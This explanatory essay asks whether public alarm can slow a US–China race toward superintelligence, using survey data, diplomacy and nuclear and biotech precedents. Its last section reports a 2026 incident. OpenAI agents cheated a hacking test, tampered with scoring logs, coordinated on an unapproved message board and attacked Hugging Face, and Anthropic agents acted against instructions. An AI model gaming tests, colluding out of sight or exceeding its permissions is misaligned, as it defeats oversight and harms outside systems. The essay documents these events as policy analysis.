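Even if campaigners keep quiet about AI's power, the race can still speed up, because officials see more evidence of that power with each new model. They get much less evidence from these models about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, so they are more likely to need someone to tell them about the danger than about what they could gain from AI.

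## What happens if the public is worried in only some of the racing countries?

American voters can press their government to slow American developers, but they have no such influence over Chinese developers. If the public is worried in only one of the racing countries, that country's caution may let a less careful rival build superintelligence first.

Americans seem more worried about AI than people in China, but a difference in public opinion doesn't always lead to the same difference in policy. In 2026, China's president sounded more cautious about AI than the American president did.

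### Public opinion in different countries

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the results of a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Overall, 59% said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, but 52% said such products made them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. More than 80% of Chinese respondents also expected AI to change their lives profoundly within five years, so their enthusiasm doesn't come from thinking AI is unimportant.

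The contrast was still there a year later. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) found Americans more pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and online disinformation than people in most of the 32 countries it surveyed. Americans were also the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. Canadians, Australians and Britons were similarly nervous, although their countries have far fewer leading developers to restrain.

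Trust in government differs even more. In 2025 only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, while 81% of Singaporeans did. The average across countries was 54%. People who trust their regulators have less reason to worry, so a calm public may still live under strict rules. Neither leading country is a popular choice to write rules for everyone else. Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025 and found that a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

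These surveys are a poor guide to what people in China think about superintelligence. Ipsos asked about AI products and services, and someone can like a translation app and still fear superintelligence. In emerging economies, online surveys can also overrepresent young, urban and educated people, as Stanford HAI notes about a different survey. And some Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

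The Chinese public also has fewer ways to influence developers. No opposition party can campaign against data centres there, and a boycott could grow only as far as the authorities allowed. Officials do watch for unrest, so anger about lost jobs might lead to new rules. On superintelligence, though, the opinions of officials, scientists and company leaders probably matter much more than the public's.

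### The debate in China

Chinese officials discuss the dangers of AI fairly openly. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, according to the state news agency Xinhua. *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), which Chinese authorities issued that September, includes loss of human control among the risks. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Trump expressed less worry than Xi, even though the American public was more worried than the Chinese public.

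Xi's words don't show that China would slow down. His government also relies on AI for economic growth, and when it talks about "control", it may partly mean the Party's control over what chatbots tell people.

In March 2024 two of China's best-known computer scientists, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, met Hinton, Bengio and others in Beijing. They signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Researchers in China also follow the American debate. Fudan University has published an analysis of Anthropic's proposal for leading laboratories to slow down or pause together, noting the proposal's strict limitations.

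Chinese companies are as divided in their statements as American ones. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Two months later Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society.

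Many Chinese commentators also see AI as a contest with the United States. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July. The commentators expected more American controls on Chinese AI and thought these would backfire. Readers who accept this account would probably see an American proposal to slow down together as a sign of weakness or a trick. Neither view would help build the trust that cooperation in a trust dilemma requires.

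### How much delay a lead can pay for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. In the second step, he wrote, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard calls this limit the "China Clause". In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

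The arithmetic is simple. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and want to delay their next models for safety work:

| American delay | Chinese delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | None | United States ahead by 3 months |
| 10 months | None | China ahead by 2 months |
| 10 months | 4 months | United States ahead by 2 months |
| 10 months | 10 months | United States ahead by 8 months |

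A country with an eight-month lead over China would stay ahead after a five-month delay, but it would lose its lead in a ten-month delay unless China also slowed down by more than two months. Even the five-month delay would leave only three months for the next problem that safety researchers discover.

Estimates of the real lead vary widely. In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that since 2023 the best Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the best American ones, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A five-month American delay would leave the United States nine months ahead if the gap were at its widest, two months ahead if it were average, and a month behind if it were at its narrowest.

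Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, gives a larger lead than Epoch does. It estimates that the United States had ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. This estimate is based on what the hardware should make possible, whereas Epoch's is based on what models can do. Epoch's figure may be smaller because Chinese developers used their chips more efficiently or learned from American models. Both estimates predate the rapid progress of 2026, and neither can fully account for unreleased models.

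Amodei writes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used it to work on alignment. A seven-month lead is too short to cover a year's delay, and a two-year delay would use up the lead even by the most generous estimate. So by his reasoning, the United States can get the time he wants only if China slows down too or the lead grows.

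In his November essay, Amodei asks the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which limit China's access to advanced chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic likewise attributes the democracies' lead to computing power. The company has a commercial interest in export controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors. The controls allow more time for safety work, but they also look hostile to Beijing and make an agreement harder to reach.

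The table assumes that an American delay has no effect on China, which may be wrong. *America First*, a newsletter essay, asks how much of each new foreign model depends on what has already become public through American models. If every month of American delay slowed China by 0.4 months, a ten-month delay would shorten the American lead by only six months, and the United States would still be two months ahead.

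The essay presents this as speculation, and the evidence is disputed. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an American official considered distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *America First* also notes that companies could release new capabilities more slowly without much slowing their internal progress. This would protect their lead but do little about dangerous models inside the companies.

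Many precautions would shrink a country's lead much less than a delay of several months would. If safety testing used 5% of American computing power, a tenfold advantage would become a 9.5-fold one. Astral Codex Ten is therefore probably right that safety rules wouldn't make the United States lose the race, as long as the rules require tests and disclosure rather than a long halt.

### Is a Chinese lead the greater danger?

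Some of Amodei's critics think he would give away too much. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in July 2025 that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. Vice President JD Vance asked in May 2025 whether China would also pause if the United States did, and raised the possibility that Americans would become dependent on Chinese AI.

Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. China is already ahead in open-weight models, and people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. Leavy argues that Amodei's plan would make it harder for Americans to compete because it expects developers to be able to withdraw a faulty model, and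 nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied.

This is a good argument about markets and influence but a weaker one about superintelligence, because downloads measure how widely people use a model, not how close its developer is to building something far more capable. Amodei can reply that the United States would stay ahead in the race to superintelligence if the delay were shorter than its lead. But nobody can measure that lead to within a few months, and an official who thinks it is only one month will oppose almost any delay.

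Critics on the other side think Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without showing it. He fears that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he says, they could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that a somewhat better model wouldn't be enough for military dominance. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI could escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* adds that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression, and that repression at home doesn't prove China is a threat to other countries.

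The contradiction affects only Amodei's military argument. If a careless Chinese project lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger whether or not Beijing wanted to dominate anyone. But this justifies an American lead only if American developers are safer than Chinese ones. The systems that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Winter 2025) gave Chinese developers lower marks than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but close to those of Meta and xAI. The index also depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The safety argument against a Chinese lead therefore partly applies to a lead by some American developers too.

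### The US-China incident hotline

The US and Chinese governments were preparing to discuss AI before the alarm of September 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, published in July, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. One consultant expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier (leading) AI model. Public worry didn't start the talks, though it may have made an agreement more attractive to both leaders.

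After Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new arrangements could stop problems from escalating.

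If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack. A quick warning over a hotline could prevent retaliation, provided Beijing believed it. But as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

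The two governments have agreed to talk about accidents while they continue to race. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow down. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

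The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond Xi's 2024 understanding with President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that someone approves the plan.

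The hotline and the military understanding are not treaties, and neither government has announced inspections to check that the other keeps its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can both keep to a slower pace only if each can quickly detect that the other has started racing. A hotline doesn't make that possible, because each side chooses what to report.

### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

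On 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI.

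The signatories promise to develop a common framework for testing advanced models, publish findings that aren't sensitive, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models they control, including during training. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers.

Little of the declaration is binding. Developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this requires little of them in countries without such standards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement and that it sets no shared limits on risk.

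The absentees matter more for the race. China, Google and Meta didn't sign, and neither did the United States, although Bessent took part in the discussions. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore made promises that some of their strongest rivals did not. This puts them at little disadvantage while the promises are vague, but stricter promises would give the absentees an advantage.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). No country has signed such a framework yet, and Guterres can't impose rules on states. A binding treaty would apply only to countries that ratified it.

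China has been more receptive than the United States to international bodies for AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. That September Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. China may find it easier to support a global framework if it expects the United States to block it, so its support doesn't show that it would accept inspectors in its own data centres. The United States could test this by offering to accept inspections if China did the same.

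## What did public pressure do to earlier dangerous technologies?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, partly because people around the world feared the fallout. They did so even though they distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now. But a few years earlier, American alarm about Soviet rockets had helped speed up the arms race. Public pressure has also changed how biologists work and helped keep useful technologies off the market.

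### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans worried that a rocket able to put a satellite in orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Senators Stuart Symington and Lyndon Johnson accused President Dwight Eisenhower of letting the Soviets get ahead in order to save money.

The general public was calmer than the senators. In one poll, 13% of Americans thought their country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), the record of a seminar held a year after the launch, concludes that if there was any trauma, it was in Washington. Officials had judged public opinion by the newspapers and overestimated how much the public cared.

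*Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of a book on Eisenhower, contrasts two historians' views of who was responsible for the Sputnik crisis. Robert Divine thought Eisenhower was right to refuse drastic measures but failed to reassure a worried country. Yanek Mieczkowski thinks most people never panicked. In his view, politicians and journalists created the crisis, and the defence industry and scientists joined in because they could expect more money. Whoever is right, Eisenhower agreed to spend more on defence than he thought necessary. The outcry also convinced the Soviets to go ahead with a second satellite, according to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*.

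American intelligence agencies then greatly overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have. The estimates in this table come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970):

| Date of estimate | Soviet missiles or launchers | Period the estimate covered |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | September 1961 |
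| Actual number | 4 | 1961 |

The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) records that US Air Force intelligence dissented in September 1961 and still put the number of Soviet missiles at about 50. The Air Force would get more missiles of its own if people believed the Soviets had many, and it leaked its high estimates to the press. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap. Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the gap, but he couldn't explain why without revealing that American spy planes were flying over the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made things worse by boasting about missiles he didn't have.

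Senior officials knew by about March 1961 that the missile gap didn't exist, but the United States went on to build 1,000 intercontinental missiles. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a discussion among historians and a former intelligence officer, the historian Tim Naftali said that Kennedy had asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, why they had to buy so many. The answer was political, as nobody wanted to be blamed if the Soviets later started a large programme. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* summarised McNamara's own analysis, which found that under expected conditions the United States could deter an attack in 1969 without any of its main new missile, the Minuteman.

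The Soviet Union had more than 200 launchers by mid-1964, according to American estimates. Historians dispute whether the American build-up caused this. The 1961 intelligence estimate suggests that it was at most part of the cause, because Soviet engineers had probably begun work on a better missile in about 1958. Wohlstetter (1974) disputed that the United States always exaggerated the threat. After the missile gap, the country underestimated Soviet missile numbers for much longer than it had overestimated them, and its spending on strategic weapons fell. The missile gap therefore shows that a false alarm can add to an arms race, but not that false alarms sustained the whole Cold War arms race.

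### The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. In 1959 scientists found radioactive deposits in wheat and milk in the northern United States. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, though its own studies raised doubts about this. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a much later government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have killed more than 11,000 Americans.

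People in many countries organised against nuclear tests. In the United States, the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing the next year while they negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961, the United States followed, and the two countries had tested more than 200 weapons by the end of 1962.

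Inspection was the main obstacle to a complete ban. Instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but they couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev would accept no more than three, and he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

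After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the anti-nuclear campaigner Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and helped draft a conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave in June 1963. In August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. Exempting underground tests removed the need for inspectors, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

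The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China did not sign it, and China tested a weapon in the atmosphere as late as 1980. It did much less to slow the arms race. The superpowers moved their tests underground, and the public lost interest once it no longer worried about fallout, as Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* (2023) recounts. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty barely limited the superpowers but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

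Scholars disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. Wittner, in *Looking Back*, considers public concern a key factor in the 1958 pause and gives Cousins a critical role in the treaty. Burr and Montford describe public opinion as one pressure among several, and emphasise Kennedy's wish to keep China and other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Both explanations are probably needed. Kennedy's advisers knew that a country could still develop weapons through underground tests, so the treaty was a weak tool against China, but it responded well to public worry about radioactive fallout in milk.

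### The nuclear freeze movement

In the early 1980s the disarmament researcher Randall Forsberg led a campaign for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. That year 18 million Americans voted on freeze proposals, and 60% supported them, according to Outrider's *Nuclear Freeze Movement*.

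Few campaigns have had support as broad as the nuclear freeze campaign's, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze. President Ronald Reagan fought the campaign and claimed that "Soviet agents" had instigated it. Wittner argues in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Reagan's administration nevertheless adapted its arms control policy to the antinuclear mood. The two countries agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and to reduce their long-range weapons in 1991.

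Conservatives usually credit these treaties to Reagan's military build-up, which they think forced the Soviets to give way. The dates don't support simply crediting American protest either. Talks on intermediate-range missiles began in November 1981, before the freeze campaign peaked. The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control*, written at the time, attributes this early start to antinuclear feeling in Europe. The talks produced no treaty until after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* reports that Gorbachev said his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups, doctors and scientists. If so, Western protesters may have influenced Gorbachev more than they influenced Reagan.

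Governments also kept control over what they gave up. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations shaped the reductions in long-range weapons to support American military superiority. Voters who want two rivals to slow down together may therefore get talks and then a treaty that each side has designed to preserve its own advantages.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might create a dangerous microbe. They suspended certain experiments in 1974. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions, such as sealed laboratories for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976. But the guidelines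 didn't bind scientists who used private money.

On the day the NIH released its guidelines for recombinant DNA research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on such research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had warned of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Residents packed the meetings, and the council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended. It also asked a board of eight citizens to study the research.

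In February 1977 the council let the research resume under rules that Time's *Doomsday* describes as only slightly stricter than the NIH's. The differences were sensible. According to the National Library of Medicine, laboratory technicians, who would be among the first infected, gained seats on the safety committees, and workers had to have safety training. The city also applied the rules to privately funded research.

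The hearings may even have helped the industry. In GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), scientists said the hearings were the reason Cambridge became a world centre of biotechnology. Clear rules probably reassured companies, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted many of them anyway.

New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, and the governor vetoed it only after what Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) calls furious lobbying by biologists.

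People still argue about whether the precautions were necessary. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years. Supporters reply that nobody could have known this in 1975, and that the precautions gave scientists time to find out. Some critics argue that Asilomar was too narrow. They say the scientists discussed laboratory accidents but left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, which made it easier for them to keep outsiders from interfering.

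### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but it changed American opinion. Devanney writes in *The anti-nukes scuppered nuclear* that until 1978 Americans favoured building nuclear plants by about two to one, and that voters had rejected proposals for a moratorium in half a dozen states. After the accident a majority turned against new plants, and regulators put more inspectors in existing ones. The free-market group FEE cites a count of more than 100 plants cancelled by 1984.

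The accident can't explain all of these cancellations. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. They think safety fears turned people against new reactors, but that high costs and strong competition were already holding the industry back.

Cost is hard to separate from opposition, however, because protests and lawsuits cause expensive delays. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if local opposition raised the cost of nuclear power.

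The strongest argument that this restraint did harm comes from a study of the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports the study's estimates that the world built nearly 400 fewer reactors than earlier trends had suggested, and that each new plant could have saved more than 800,000 years of life by reducing air pollution from fossil fuels. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) adds that delays in building new plants kept older, less safe ones running. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which suggests that coal and oil interests exploited public fear.

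The figure of 400 reactors depends on the assumption that construction would otherwise have continued at its earlier pace, which is doubtful, at least in the United States, given the industry's problems before 1979. But even if the study is off by a factor of ten, the unbuilt reactors would have saved far more people than Chernobyl killed.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europeans did not object to genetically modified (GM) food at first. Two British supermarket chains sold GM tomato purée from 1995 to 1997 without incident, according to The Conversation's *GM foods*. Protests grew when American GM soya began to arrive. Murphy and Levidow's *Introduction* describes how shops then removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and how European politicians imposed an unofficial moratorium on new approvals in 1999.

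Research suffered too. *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (Mitchell, 2003), published in *Nature Biotechnology*, reported that field trials in the European Union had fallen by 87% since 1998. The World Trade Organization later ruled against the moratorium, but shoppers and retailers remained sceptical of genetically modified food.

The Conversation's article blames environmental groups for Europe's moratorium on GM crops, saying they needed a new cause and frightened the public. Another explanation is mad cow disease. In 1996 the British government admitted that infected beef had probably killed people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, so people had good reason to doubt official assurances about other foods. Either way, the moratorium probably did more to deprive European farmers and researchers of a useful technology than to protect anyone's health. It also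 didn't stop the technology, because American farmers kept planting GM crops and the research moved elsewhere.

### Do the same conditions hold for superintelligence?

Six famous cases can't prove what makes public pressure succeed, especially since several conditions changed at once. They do suggest where to look:

| Case | Hazard people could see | Who had to hold back | Could others check? | What holding back would cost |
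|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | A satellite overhead, but not the missiles | Two superpowers | Not until satellites photographed the sites | Feared loss of the ability to deter an attack |
| Test ban | Fallout in food | Three governments | Yes, except underground | Little, since underground tests continued |
| Nuclear freeze | Growing arsenals and talk of war | Two superpowers | Partly | New weapons on both sides |
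| Recombinant DNA | None | Laboratories in each city | Yes, through local committees | A few months' research |
| Nuclear power | Reactor accidents | Utilities | Yes | Cleaner electricity, though coal was available |
| GM crops | None | Farmers and food companies | Mostly, through tests and labels | Some profit and better crops |

Superintelligence has no equivalent of radioactive milk. A model that is close to becoming dangerous may look to its users like a better version of a product they enjoy. Most people seem not to have noticed even the Hugging Face attack. A larger accident might change this. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* advises campaigners to influence the media before such an accident, perhaps with realistic fiction. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, opened less than two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident and helped the public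 imagine what might have happened.

The test ban also moved nuclear tests underground, where the public stopped noticing them even though the danger remained. AI developers could similarly keep their most capable models for internal use, so that the public would see only the safer ones. Recombinant DNA is a more hopeful precedent, because biologists suspended their own experiments even though nobody could see the hazard. But they did this before the public heard about the experiments, and no leading AI developer suspended its work after the 2023 pause letter.

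Few organisations can afford to compete at the frontier of AI, and most are in the United States or China. A similarly small group was behind the test ban. That ban helped even though France and China kept testing, because each atmospheric test the superpowers gave up meant less fallout. But with superintelligence, one reckless developer may be enough to cause a global disaster, so an agreement that covers most developers might leave much of the risk in place. A ban in a single region would have the same weakness as Europe's GM moratorium, and the consequences would be much worse if the work moved to a less careful country.

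Outsiders can only partly check compliance, because they can see data centres but not what the models inside are doing. If governments followed the example of the test ban, they would limit only what outsiders can easily measure, such as the size of data centres. Developers would then put more effort into better algorithms, just as the superpowers did with underground tests. A country that is behind in AI might also refuse inspectors, as Khrushchev did, to keep its rival from finding out how far behind it is.

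The money and military power at stake are the biggest reason to doubt that public pressure would restrain superintelligence. Such pressure worked best when holding back required little sacrifice or a substitute was available, as when shops replaced one kind of soya with another. Superintelligence could bring enormous profits and perhaps lasting military dominance. That makes it most like the missiles of 1961, which American leaders kept building even after they learned that the threat was imaginary.

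Kennedy didn't have to worry that American missiles would attack Washington on their own, so the comparison with superintelligence is limited in an important way. Leaders who feared losing control of a superintelligence would have a selfish reason to stop building it that Kennedy didn't have with missiles.

Supporters of fast AI development can fairly cite nuclear power as a case where fear of a technology caused more deaths than the technology itself. Delaying superintelligence could likewise postpone medicines and other benefits that would save many lives. But humanity survived Chernobyl, learned from it and could have gone back to building reactors, while it might not get a second chance after losing control of a superintelligence. A delay could therefore be justified even if the danger later turned out to be exaggerated.

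## Did the alarm of September 2026 slow the developers down?

On 12 September 2026, within nine hours of each other, the heads of four leading AI developers publicly supported slower progress. Their statements followed a summer of security incidents and a week of alarm in Congress, so their next actions are the closest thing yet to a test of whether awareness of superintelligence can restrain a race. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed some of their training. AI was still improving very quickly, and nobody could tell whether it would have improved faster without the pledge.

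### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each ran in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have kept it apart from the others. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation, reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days working out how to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs.

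*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents set up a message board without the company's approval and used it to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days in total at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity leading up to the breach began in May, and that the main attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. So OpenAI had weeks in which closer monitoring might have caught the problem. It has since begun examining its agents' written reasoning and use of tools much more closely.

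OpenAI's technical report says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype the company never meant to release. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get.

OpenAI responded by pausing training for two weeks, according to Kahn (2026). By early September, Anthropic had also paused training, after its own agents took real-world actions against their instructions. Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model had kept its initial belief that it was in a simulation. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry thought both pauses resulted directly from an open letter by employees of leading developers. The pseudonymous commentator Roon welcomed the pauses but suggested that next time companies act "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

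The letter may have helped bring about the pauses, but a company that has just lost control of its agents has an obvious reason to stop training even without a letter. The pauses also came before the September alarm, so the alarm can't have caused them.

### From a resignation to four endorsements

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a public post, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call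 it fake. He said that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger's personal estimate was a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, and Hubinger said Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. The reply made the resignation much harder to dismiss as the complaint of one unhappy employee.

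*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes legislators begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session so that it could act on AI. The midterms were 51 days away, and some legislators had realised that a crackdown could win votes.

At 10 a.m. on 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In January he had considered slowing AI basically impossible, since autocracies would continue without restraint, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*. Amodei now gave two reasons for changing his mind:

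- AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Developers call this recursive self-improvement.
- The Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Equally misaligned but more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

He also explained why he had not supported the pause campaigners proposed in 2023. The models of that time couldn't plan, deceive or hack well enough to be worth studying for those dangers, so developers would have had little to do with the extra time. He wrote that current models could teach researchers a great deal. This is a reasonable argument for waiting until 2026, but it also means developers would start slowing down only once their models were dangerous enough to study.

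Of the essay's three steps (embedded evaluators, common limits among companies in democracies, and global coordination), Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first.

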